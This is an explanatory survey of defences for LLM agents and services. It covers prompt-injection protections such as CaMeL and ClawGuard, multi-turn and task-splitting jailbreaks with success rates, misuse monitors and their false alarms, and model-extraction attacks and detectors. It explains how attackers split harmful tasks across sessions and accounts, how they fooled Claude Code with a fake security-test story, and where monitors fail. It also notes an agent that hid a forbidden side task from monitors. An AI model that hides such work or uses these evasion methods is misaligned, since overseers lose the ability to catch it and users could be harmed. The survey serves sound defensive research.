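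ClawGuard adds less overhead. It increased token use by about 5% on average across three benchmarks of web, operating-system and programming tasks, although Zhao and colleagues didn't measure delay in detail. The agents kept 95.1% of their original performance when users could approve up to three unclear actions per task, and 87.4% when the system refused all of them. The lower figure is the fairer one to compare with the security results, because the system also refused every unclear action in the security tests. Performance fell most on web tasks, where the agents kept 78.5% without approvals.

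### Agents that have to improvise

The usual objection is that agents are useful because they can decide what to do as they go. A programming agent, for example, chooses its next command after reading an error message, so nobody can write its plan in advance. Zhao and colleagues raise this objection to CaMeL, which they consider incompatible with open-ended agents.

How serious this is depends on the work. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent had to see untrusted data before choosing its actions. Only 5% of the office tasks required this, compared with about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. The tasks are invented, so the shares may differ in a real company, but they suggest that an email assistant could do much of its work from a fixed plan.

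Agents that operate a computer through its screen lose much more performance. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write out responses to anything that might appear on the screen, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The protected agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. Planning also uses a lot of tokens. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a related design, COBRA, in which planning and annotation used 42% of the tokens with Sonnet-5 and 64% with kimi-k2.5.

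The objection is right about some agents, but giving an agent complete freedom doesn't solve the problem either. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* argues that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so it is better to build agents for narrower jobs. If a company insists on a general agent, checking each tool call, as ClawGuard does, fits better than a fixed plan but gives weaker guarantees.

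Labels can also relax the restrictions for chosen sources. If the employee wants her assistant to carry out her manager's requests, the company could mark mail from the manager's authenticated address as trusted. The planner could then read those messages and act on them. An attacker could still reach the planner by taking over the manager's account or by writing text that the manager forwards.

### Products that enforce rules on actions

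The clearest commercial examples are agents with built-in approval rules, not guardrail products. Kolluri and colleagues report that GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code runs read-only tools by itself but asks the user to approve other tool calls, and that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Computer Use also rely on human confirmation before consequential actions. These rules apply to what the agent is about to do, whether or not the text it has read looks suspicious. But they are much cruder than CaMeL or FIDES because they ignore where the data in a call came from, so they may interrupt the user over a harmless call.

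Guardrail products have moved partway toward this kind of design. AWS's new gateway is a good place to block a tool call, but it runs the same guardrails that score text. Lakera's Dangerous Deviation examines tool calls, but it still relies on detection rather than fixed rules. It is unclear how many vendors offer fixed rules based on where data came from. CaMeL, FIDES and ClawGuard are research systems with public code.

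The stronger designs need control over how the agent runs, whereas a filter can work with any application that sends it text. CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of that output, so developers must document what every tool returns. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found this documentation necessary on both of its benchmarks, but calls it a modest, one-time job. Costa and colleagues also had to wrap each tool in code that attaches the labels.

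CaMeL's interpreter also has to be secure. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which considers how companies might deploy the system, warns that features inherited from Python make strong guarantees difficult. It recommends using a small language designed for security instead.

A vendor could supply most of this software, but each company has to set its own policies. For the email assistant to use labels, for example, the company would have to decide which suppliers' addresses it trusts and who may see the profit forecast, and keep both lists up to date. ClawGuard avoids some of this work by drafting rules from the user's request, which probably makes it the easiest of these designs to turn into a product.

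## Why attacks spread over several steps are hard to detect

The rules that protect the email assistant from hostile mail apply to each action separately. They wouldn't stop the thief who uses an employee's login to make three harmless-looking requests over a week, starting with a question about who approves payments, because the employee is allowed to make each request. To catch the thief, a defender has to recognise what the requests accomplish together, and that depends first on how much of the sequence the defender can see.

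### What the defender can see

A gradual escalation takes place entirely within one conversation. In Crescendo, an example that Russinovich and two colleagues described in 2024, the user opens with a harmless question and moves towards forbidden material in small steps that build on the model's own answers. The same year, Scale AI had people try to jailbreak models over several turns, and they succeeded about 70% of the time, according to Isak and Dressman's *Magnet* (2026). A product that receives the full conversation has all the evidence of such an attack but may not recognise it.

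A user can also divide a harmful task into parts that look harmless and request them in separate sessions, through separate accounts or from separate companies. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that two models can be more dangerous together than either alone. A weak model without safeguards splits the task, a strong model with safeguards answers the parts, and the weak model assembles the result. The strong model's provider never receives the original harmful request, and the attacker may be the only one who has all the parts.

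Other attacks happen inside an agent. Text from a hostile email can enter the agent's memory and take effect weeks later, as in the mock assistant that Greshake and colleagues built. By then the email is no longer in the conversation, so a detector that checks the later session receives an innocent question from the employee and what looks like the agent's own notes. The company can log everything the agent reads, stores and does, so it may have the evidence, but it has to connect two log entries made weeks apart.

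### Dividing a task often works better than asking

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 50 multiple-choice biosecurity questions, selected because well-guarded models refuse them and weak models usually get them wrong. The attacker could query the guarded model 12 times per question, and an attack succeeded if it produced the right answer. The table gives the success rates for four of the seven models, with the best version of the divided task in the last column.

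| Guarded model | Asked directly | Crescendo | Divided task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 20.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 53.3% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 50.6% |

Dividing the task into parts made the most difference with the models that refused most often. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions but 48% of the parts. Some of the increase in score is luck, because a refusal scores nothing, while the weak model that combines the answers to the parts can guess among the options.

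Isak and Dressman tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on two harmful projects, one of them a phishing kit. They submitted the same parts of each project in three ways and counted an attempt as successful if a language model judged that the results contained at least half of what the project needed. Across nine models, 18.7% of attempts succeeded when all the parts were in one prompt, 26% when they were spread over one conversation and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session. The models also refused less often the more the parts were separated. Dividing the task made no meaningful difference for two of the nine models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the study covered only two projects, the averages are weak evidence about other kinds of harm.

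In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The operators gave the agent small technical tasks without the context that would have revealed their purpose, and told it that it was working for a security company on a defensive test. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, spent ten days mapping it and closed the accounts as it identified them. A provider can therefore detect an attack split into small tasks, but Anthropic did not detect this one early enough to prevent every break-in.

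Less skilled attackers divide tasks too. Brown and colleagues cite the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about subjects such as ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb. A filter that refused such questions would turn away many harmless people.

### Why a filter cannot judge the parts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, gave a general argument that output filters can't prevent this. Let $w$ be a text that the provider forbids, such as a working piece of malicious software. It consists of parts $e_1, \dots, e_n$ and a structure $S$, which is the knowledge of how they fit together:

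$$w = S(e_1, \dots, e_n)$$

The filter checks whether each output belongs to the set of permitted texts. Every part of $w$ may belong to that set even though $w$ does not, since a function that copies a file or sends a message has many ordinary uses. If the user requests each part in a separate conversation, the filter never receives the parts together or the structure that combines them. It could block the parts, but that would also block everyone who wants them for ordinary reasons.

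The argument depends on the assumptions that the filter checks each output separately and that the user knows or can learn the structure and knows which permitted requests will produce the parts. Glukhov and colleagues point out that these assumptions can make the attack useless. For example, a model has to be allowed to output letters, and any forbidden text can be built from them, but a user who knew which letters to request would already have the text. The argument therefore rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how much an attacker gains in practice. Brown and colleagues measure that gain as the attacker's success rate with the strong model's help minus the weak model's success rate on its own.

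Glukhov and colleagues also prove a stricter result about single outputs. Suppose a model can disguise its answer with any reversible code the user describes, and the filter doesn't know which codes the user can undo. Any harmless-looking output might then be a forbidden text in disguise, so the filter has to permit everything or nothing. The proof doesn't cover a filter that also reads the user's instructions, where the code would appear, but such a filter would still have no access to parts of a forbidden text requested elsewhere.

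### Forty messages, forty chances of a false alarm

Many products judge each message alone, and better training doesn't let them see the earlier ones. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that keeps learning. It collects new jailbreaks from the web, and when it catches a harmful answer to a prompt it had let through, it adds that prompt to its collection. On one of three models, it detected 93.9% of the jailbreaks in the test. However, it compares each prompt and answer with known attacks and keeps no history of what each user has asked. A question such as "Who approves payments?" resembles no known jailbreak, and the system can't use the user's earlier questions to recognise it as part of an attack.

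Brown and colleagues measured how much worse Llama Guard 3, an open detector from Meta, performs when a harmful task is divided into parts. Given one prompt at a time, it separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing, but scored only 0.60 on the parts of divided tasks. Further training on examples of exactly these attacks raised the figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

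A company might hope to make up for weak evidence in each message by watching for any flag in a long conversation. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages, its errors are independent, and one flag is enough to stop a conversation. The share of harmless 40-message conversations that it stops is

$$1 - 0.995^{40} \approx 18\%$$

The detector would have to keep its false flags to about one in 8,000 harmless messages to stop only 0.5% of those conversations. Waiting for a second flag would reduce the share stopped from 18% to about 1.7%, but it would give an attacker more time, and it wouldn't help if no part of a divided task raised a flag.

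Errors within a conversation aren't independent. A novelist writing about a poisoning may trigger the detector on every page, while a colleague who writes invoices never does. This would bring the share of conversations stopped below 18%, but the product would keep interrupting the same few people, who would have good reason to ask for it to be switched off.

### What it takes to keep a history

A monitor can read the whole conversation each time a message arrives. This gives it the context, but in a 40-message conversation it still makes 40 decisions, so its false alarms also accumulate. If the messages are all the same length, it also processes the equivalent of 820 messages instead of 40, unless it can reuse its earlier work.

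Following a user across sessions also requires storing what they type. For the email assistant, that would mean keeping a searchable record of everything staff had asked, including questions about illness or a difficult manager. Google Cloud avoids keeping such a record by discarding text after each check, but this prevents it from detecting attacks spread across sessions.

Encryption sharpens the conflict. With homomorphic encryption, a server can run a language model on text it cannot read. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that this also hides jailbreaks from the server, and proposes running the detector on the encrypted text as well. The user receives either the answer or a refusal, and the server doesn't learn which. That works for a single prompt, but the provider couldn't count how many of a customer's requests the detector had refused, so it would have little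 basis for investigating the customer. The paper also describes attacks over several turns as particularly challenging for existing guardrails.

### Accounts that nobody can link

A complete history of requests is of limited use if the service can't tell which ones belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how serious this problem is for an ideal defender. This defender knows exactly what every request provides, remembers everything and has unlimited computing power, but doesn't know who combines the answers outside the service.

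When three accounts each request one part of a harmful task, they may belong to one attacker, or to three strangers who each need one part for honest work. If the service receives the same records in both cases, any rule it applies will lead to the same decisions. Analysing the model's answers or internal activity doesn't help, because these depend on the requests and so are also the same in both cases.

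The defender can still stop a task by blocking one necessary part, but it then also blocks honest users who want that part. If the attacker gets only one attempt and the service can't distinguish the attacker's requests from honest ones for the same parts, the lowest attack success rate it can achieve is

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right)$$

Here $B$ is the number of those honest requests that the service blocks on average, and $D$ is the number it would have to block to stop every task. Sun and colleagues assembled 91 programming tasks with 365 parts in total. With one honest request for each part, stopping all the tasks means blocking 91 of the 365 honest requests, about 25%. If the service blocked only 1% of them, attack success would still be about 96%.

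Attacks are easier to stop when the service can recognise honest users' accounts. In one arrangement of the traffic, honest users kept returning through familiar accounts while the attacker used new ones. The service could then stop every one-attempt attack by treating new accounts with suspicion, which blocked about 0.8% of honest requests. When honest users also arrived through new accounts, stopping these attacks meant blocking 17.5% of honest requests. Retries made attacks harder to stop even when honest users had familiar accounts. With no more than 1% of honest requests blocked, attack success rose to 37% when the attacker could try each part twice and to 92% with sixteen tries.

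Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies, including no defence and several adapted from published monitors. They allowed a policy to block at most 1% of the matching honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On kinds of task new to the defences, every policy that stayed within these limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed at the first attempt.

These results apply best to public services, where opening another account is easy. Employees sign in to the email assistant with work accounts, so the thief's three requests arrive under one name, and the company could easily link them if its product kept them. Public services can reduce the problem by making new accounts harder to open, for instance by requiring payment or identity checks. Linking accounts also matters when a rival copies a model through many accounts.

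Researchers also have few real attack sequences to learn from, because public collections of conversations don't show which accounts belong together or who combined the answers. They therefore construct examples and discard most of them. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 questions to obtain 50 in biology and some more in cybersecurity. Sun and colleagues began with 500 tasks and used 91 in their main tests.

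*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) provides a much larger collection, with about 6,200 records of agents at work. But one model wrote all the agents' messages and invented all the tool results, so a monitor trained on the collection could learn patterns in that model's output instead of the signs of an attack. The labels are also uncertain. When two models separately marked where the harm began in 40 of the records, they chose the same message only 67.5% of the time.

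### Monitors that read the whole exchange

Detectors seem to work better when they see more of a single conversation. Anthropic's earlier safeguard checked the user's prompt with one classifier and the model's answer with another, and testers found ways to make each look harmless when read alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a classifier that reads the answer as the model writes it, along with the preceding conversation.

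Testers then tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew out answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries against the old design and two in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate. These numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four discoveries on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. The two systems also guarded different models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much.

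The new classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by having a lightweight classifier read everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a better one. In the final version, the lightweight classifier uses the guarded model's internal activity. This version needs less than a fortieth of the compute of the first whole-exchange classifier and flagged 0.05% of real traffic. If all those flags were false and independent, about 2% of harmless conversations with 40 exchanges would contain at least one, compared with 18% in the earlier example.

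In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the final version. Experts outside the test programme had found such methods for an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort. This is good evidence that a provider can protect a narrow subject within a conversation with acceptable overhead. A guardrail vendor would find it hard to copy the part that uses the least computation, because it needs access to the model's internal activity. The classifier also cannot connect two conversations.

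### Monitors that follow requests or actions

In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed sequential monitors to detect harmful tasks divided across several requests. After each new request, a small language model reads all the requests so far and estimates whether they serve a harmful goal. Pramod and colleagues retested this approach and compared it with monitors that judge what the agent does. They used both harmful tasks that a user had divided into three to thirteen parts and indirect injections from AgentDojo.

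They also checked when each monitor raised its first flag. A monitor gets credit only if that flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. In one example, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a fraudulent email, and at message 68 it sends stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would interrupt work that was still harmless, and a flag at message 71 would come too late. The results below use Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor. The timing columns give the share of attacks flagged at the right time, with the monitor allowed to wrongly flag at most 10% of harmless records.

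| What the monitor judges | Divided tasks, AUROC | Divided tasks, flagged in time | Injections, AUROC | Injections, flagged in time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent's current action, without history | 0.90 | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
| The combined purpose of the tasks, with full history | 0.96 | 17% | 0.52 | Limit not met |
| The requests so far (Chen and colleagues' method, with step-by-step reasoning) | 0.96 | 26% | 0.59 | 0% |
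| The agent's current action, with full history | 0.95 | 43% | 0.99 | 95% |
| Suspicious passages extracted from the history | 0.95 | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |

A monitor that looked for a harmful purpose in the tasks did well when the user was the attacker, but only about as well as chance when the hostile instruction was in a tool result. A monitor that saw the same history but judged the agent's actions worked in both cases. A company that can use only one of them should probably monitor actions.

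The high scores on divided tasks are less impressive than they look. A monitor with no history reached 0.90, so many of these records must contain a step that looks harmful by itself. In the test by Brown and colleagues, where the attacker submitted only questions, a detector without history scored far lower. The 10% limit on false alarms is also generous, since few companies would accept interrupting one in ten harmless conversations.

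Most of the badly timed flags came too early. Flagging early is safer than flagging late because it still stops the attack, but it suggests that the monitors were reacting more to the subject than to the harm. Pramod and colleagues tested this with records in which the agent refused as soon as the request became harmful. Most of the monitors that judged actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these records, although the agent had done nothing wrong.

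The injected instructions in this test took effect within a few messages, so the results don't show whether a monitor would catch text that an agent stores and obeys a month later. The closest evidence Pramod and colleagues cite is a study by Hills and colleagues in which an agent hid a forbidden side task across several changes to a software project. Only a monitor that tracked growing suspicion caught it, while monitors that were just given more history missed it. For stored text, a company may not have to depend on detection. If the agent's memory keeps the labels that systems such as FIDES attach to data, a note derived from an outsider's email will still count as untrusted when the agent rereads it.

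### Following one user across sessions

Brown's group also tried to recognise harmful users instead of harmful prompts. Their monitor scores every prompt a user sends, keeps the 30 most suspicious and asks a language model whether they look like misuse when read together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUROC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the specially trained Llama Guard it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the extra history helped the stronger model more. Keeping 30 prompts also takes fewer resources and is less intrusive than keeping everything. But the group found that an attacker who mixed in enough harmless requests could still raise the number of false alarms considerably, and their method assumes that each user keeps one account.

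Isak and Dressman object to any method that decides early which prompts are worth remembering. A login page or a piece of code for sending email may look ordinary until the same user obtains the part that makes it dangerous. Their detector, Magnet, therefore records what each session produced. Experts first list the components of known kinds of attack. Each session becomes a row of ones and zeros that shows which components it supplied, and the user's inventory $I$ combines the rows:

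$$I = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_k$$

Here $v_j$ is the row for session $j$, and $\lor$ means that a component stays in the inventory once any session has supplied it. The detector flags the user when the inventory contains a chosen share of any attack's components. Harmless sessions can't dilute the inventory because they remove nothing from it.

Inventories that only grow are also a problem for honest users. Over a year, an employee who tests the company's defences could collect most components of a phishing kit. The thief with the stolen login and the finance director's new assistant could also end up with identical inventories. Isak and Dressman see this as a reason to judge intent separately, and they leave attackers who use several accounts to later work.

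Sometimes the parts of an attack come together in something the defender owns, such as a company's source code. A reviewer can then inspect the finished product instead of reconstructing it from the requests, but even this isn't reliable. Isak and Dressman describe a benchmark, MOSAIC-Bench, in which a series of innocent-looking work orders led programming agents to write exploitable code in 53% to 86% of cases. Language models that reviewed the flawed changes approved about a quarter of them.

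### Whether a sequence reveals its purpose

A monitor that can detect the purpose of a request should block attackers more often than honest users who ask for the same things. Sun and colleagues measure this by dividing the share of attack requests a monitor blocks by the share of matching honest requests it blocks. A ratio of 1 means the monitor blocks both at the same rate, so it may detect what a request provides but not why somebody wants it. The median ratio was 1.03 across 1,381 combinations of monitor and settings on unfamiliar tasks.

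That result doesn't settle the question, because Sun and colleagues made the two kinds of request indistinguishable by assigning the attacker's role evenly among matching requests. Real attackers may be distinguishable by the order of their requests, their timing or how they react to a refusal. To find out, researchers would need complete histories from confirmed attacks and from honest users who wanted the same parts, such as security testers and new assistants. They would also have to count false alarms per person over months, and let the attackers retry and open new accounts.

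They should also run each monitor with the requests alone, then again with account records such as payment details. If the ratio were well above 1 for the requests alone, a vendor could build a product that infers purpose from the sequence of requests. If it rose only with the account records, the useful evidence would be about who the user is, and better analysis of the text couldn't replace it. Providers hold most of the histories this test would need, but even theirs would be a biased sample, because confirmed attacks are the ones somebody has already caught.

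## Why model extraction looks like ordinary use

A rival copying the email assistant's model may never request anything that helps with an attack, because ordinary summaries and replies are enough to copy it. Someone who splits a harmful task into innocent parts still has to make such a request. The provider's ability to detect copying depends partly on what the rival is trying to take.

### Parameters, behaviour and reasoning

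| What the attacker takes | What it requires | What it yields | What the provider receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Precise numerical outputs, such as the probability of each possible answer | Some or all of the numbers inside the model | Many queries, sometimes with unusual settings |
| Behaviour | Ordinary answers to many questions | Another model that answers similarly | Questions an honest customer could ask |
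| Reasoning traces | Access to the intermediate text, or prompts that make the model write out its reasoning | Training examples that show how to reach an answer | Requests for explanations |

A rival who wants to sell a competing email assistant needs only a copy that handles email as well as the original. The copy can have different parameters and word its replies differently.

Reasoning traces can make imitation more effective because they include the steps leading to an answer. If the employee asks how much to pay a supplier, the answer may be a single figure, but the trace might show the model matching the invoice to an order, subtracting a credit note and checking the due date. A model trained on many such traces gets examples of the procedure as well as the figure.

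### Solving for a small model's parameters

For simple models, an attacker can recover the parameters with school algebra. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, demonstrated this on logistic regression, which multiplies each of $d$ inputs by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$ and converts the total into a probability $p$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}} \quad\text{so}\quad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+\beta$$

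The attacker chooses the inputs $x$ and receives $p$, so each answer gives one linear equation in the $d$ weights and the constant. Solving for them almost always takes just $d+1$ random queries, or three for a model with two inputs.

Tramèr and colleagues tested model extraction on models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's machine-learning service. They copied a digit-recognition model with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. On a similar service, BigML, they copied decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of branching questions. The larger tree took 4,013 queries, which would have cost between about 40 cents and $20 at BigML's minimum charge. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* later presented algorithms proven to reconstruct tree-based models perfectly.

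These attacks relied on the precise probabilities that the services returned. When Tramèr and colleagues used only the predicted label, they could still make copies that agreed with the original on over 99% of possible inputs, but some attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries. Researchers are still studying how the difficulty grows for larger neural networks. Ito, Miura and Todo question whether the work grows only as a fixed power of the network's size in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025).

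### One layer of a commercial language model

Language models are too large and complicated to solve in this way, but their last step is simple. To choose the next token, the model computes a hidden vector, which is a list of $h$ numbers. It multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix $M$ to get a score for each of the $l$ tokens in its vocabulary. The attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) relies on $h$ being much smaller than $l$. In Meta's LLaMA models, for example, $h$ is between 4,096 and 8,192, while $l$ is 32,000.

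Suppose an attacker sends $n$ prompts and arranges the resulting lists of scores as the columns of a matrix $Q$. If $V$ contains the $n$ hidden vectors, then

$$Q = MV \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \operatorname{rank}(Q) \leq h$$

The rank is the largest number of columns you can pick so that none is a sum of multiples of the others. In a toy model with a hidden size of two and a vocabulary of five tokens, every answer is a list of five scores, and each list is a sum of multiples of the same two columns of $M$. Once the attacker has two answers that aren't multiples of each other, any further answer is a combination of those two, so the rank stays at two however many prompts the attacker sends.

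With a real model, the attacker sends prompts until the rank of $Q$ stops growing, and that rank is the hidden size. Rounding errors add a little noise to $Q$, so Carlini and colleagues estimated the rank by looking for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes to $Q$. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, this method gave 2,047.

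The attacker can also use the collected scores to recover $MG$, the matrix $M$ multiplied by an unknown $h \times h$ matrix $G$. Carlini and colleagues prove that scores alone cannot determine $M$ exactly for models of the usual design.

Commercial services didn't return complete lists of scores. OpenAI's service returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens with a setting called logit bias. The researchers could reconstruct the complete lists by combining these two features over many queries. OpenAI gave them permission to test five models and confirmed that they had found the right hidden size for each.

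| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The result was surprising mainly because outsiders could recover any exact parameters of a commercial language model. The attack didn't produce a working copy, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to earlier layers. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

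This form of extraction is also comparatively easy to notice. Recovering ada's last layer took up to 20 million queries, which depended on a setting that a provider can monitor, restrict or remove. A rival who imitates the model's behaviour needs only its answers, and a provider can't withhold those without closing the service.

### How PRADA detects copying from distances

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, proposed a detector that examines how one account's queries relate to each other. They designed it as a general method and tested it on models that classify images. For each new image $x_i$, PRADA finds the distance to the nearest earlier image from the same account that the model placed in the same category:

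$$d_i = \min_{j<i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

To save memory, it compares new images with a growing selection of earlier ones instead of all of them.

Juuti and colleagues expected an honest customer's distances to roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Attackers at the time often had few real images, so they made more by altering the ones they had in a controlled way. Many of the resulting distances were almost equal, so their distribution had spikes instead of a bell shape.

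After 100 queries, PRADA removes extreme values and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test for normality:

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Here $d_{(i)}$ are the distances sorted by size, $\bar d$ is their mean, and the constants $a_i$ reflect how ordered values from a normal distribution would be spaced. $W$ is close to 1 when the distances look normally distributed. PRADA flags the account if $W$ falls below a threshold.

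On a model that recognises handwritten digits, PRADA raised no false alarms for simulated honest customers at a threshold of 0.96. It needed 120 and 130 queries to catch two attacks that used altered images, and 5,560 to catch a method from Tramèr and colleagues. On a model that recognises traffic signs, it avoided false alarms at a threshold of 0.87 and caught three attacks, but missed a fourth that Juuti and colleagues had designed themselves.

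With the threshold raised to 0.94, PRADA caught that attack after 440 queries. The false positive rate was 0.1%, but this figure excludes a group of honest users representing self-driving cars, which triggered many false alarms. Such cars photograph the same sign repeatedly as they approach it, so the images were too similar to each other to fit the expected pattern. Juuti and colleagues concede that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

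PRADA also depends on attackers running short of real images. It usually caught them soon after they switched to altered ones. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to attacks that copy a model by querying it only with real images.

### Natural questions and honest bulk users

Someone copying a language model doesn't have this shortage, because the internet contains more real questions, emails and articles than any attacker could submit. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, applied PRADA to text after converting each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so an alarm gave no useful evidence of copying.

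Request volume doesn't separate the two groups either. An insurer that wants summaries of 50,000 old claims will send a long series of similar requests, perhaps overnight and from a program. A rival collecting summaries to train its own model might do the same.

Liu and colleagues got much better results by comparing a batch of new queries with past honest traffic. Their detector uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures whether two collections appear to come from the same distribution. If $X$ is the honest traffic, $Y$ is the new batch, and $\bar k$ is the average similarity of pairs of queries, then

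$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar k(X,X) + \bar k(Y,Y) - 2\bar k(X,Y)$$

If the new queries resemble the old ones as much as each group resembles itself, the result is close to zero. The detector, which requires no examples of attacks, raises an alarm when the result is higher than in 95% of comparisons between batches of benign queries.

With batches of 1,500 queries, the detector caught every batch made up entirely of extraction queries and wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest batches. It caught 93.7% of batches in which a tenth of the queries were extraction queries, but only 59.0% when the share was a twentieth. Such mixed traffic was much harder to detect in smaller batches. In a separate test with 100 queries per batch, the detector caught only 4.8% of the batches that were one-tenth extraction.

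The 0.3% false positive rate probably understates the problem for honest bulk users. In each comparison, Liu and colleagues split one collection of ordinary queries, using most of it as the reference and the rest to measure false alarms, so the honest traffic had the same kind of content as the reference. The test doesn't show how often the detector would flag an honest but unusual customer, such as one who suddenly submits 50,000 insurance claims to a service that mostly handles recipes.

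The reference traffic also has to be free of attackers' queries, which is hard to ensure if some copying has gone unnoticed. When attackers' queries made up 5% of the reference, the detector wrongly flagged 62.7% of honest batches.

### Copying through many accounts

PRADA monitors each account separately, so an attacker with enough accounts can avoid it, as Juuti and colleagues acknowledge. Pooling every customer's traffic would dilute the attacker's queries among honest ones, so the provider again has to work out which accounts belong together.

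In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), an independent researcher starts from a few known accounts and searches for others whose request timing suggests they share the same software. An earlier test based on content identified only 12% to 31% of the accounts in a copying campaign, although 94% to 100% of the accounts it named belonged to one.

Suppose a program has eight workers that share 40 accounts. Each worker sends a request, waits for the answer and then uses another account. No more than eight accounts are ever busy, and when one becomes idle, another soon starts. The number of requests in progress therefore varies much less than it would for 40 independent customers. If $X_i$ is the number of requests in progress on account $i$, the ratio

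$$R = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X_1+\dots+X_{40})}{\operatorname{Var}(X_1)+\dots+\operatorname{Var}(X_{40})}$$

is about 1 for independent accounts and below 1 for accounts that take turns.

When 20% of a group's accounts were already known, a method based on timing ranked the rest above unrelated accounts with an AUROC of at least 0.92 within 20 minutes. This held for several common ways of distributing requests, in tests that included real traffic with artificial groups added. When Khilar searched the real traffic without any known accounts, the method failed to find added groups that rotated through their accounts.

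Timing can show that accounts share software, but it can't show why, so even a perfect link between accounts doesn't prove that they are copying a model. Khilar included an honest company that spread its work over ten accounts, and its traffic had the same pattern as an extraction campaign's.

Attackers who hide the purpose of their questions get a less capable copy of the model, so a detector can reduce the copy's value even if it doesn't catch them. Khilar cites measurements of how much a small model learned from 3,000 questions and answers. Its score on a school mathematics test rose by 10.4 percentage points when the questions came from a public mathematics collection, but by only 2.2 points when they were real users' prompts weighted towards mathematics, which were the hardest to detect. Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off on a film review classification test, where less conspicuous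 queries produced copies that were about 67% accurate, compared with 76% for ordinary extraction.

### A limit from cryptography

Better statistics can't always detect model extraction. Canetti and Karchmer showed in *Covert Learning* (2021) that someone can learn from a series of queries while hiding what they are learning from an observer who sees every query and answer. In 2023 Karchmer applied this idea to defences that use the distribution of a customer's queries to detect extraction.

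Such a defence should let honest customers use the model freely and stop anyone from copying it. Karchmer proved that no efficient defence of this kind can do both for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can represent, meaning a tree whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs. An attacker can learn such a model from the answers to queries that the defence must accept if it is to accept honest ones.

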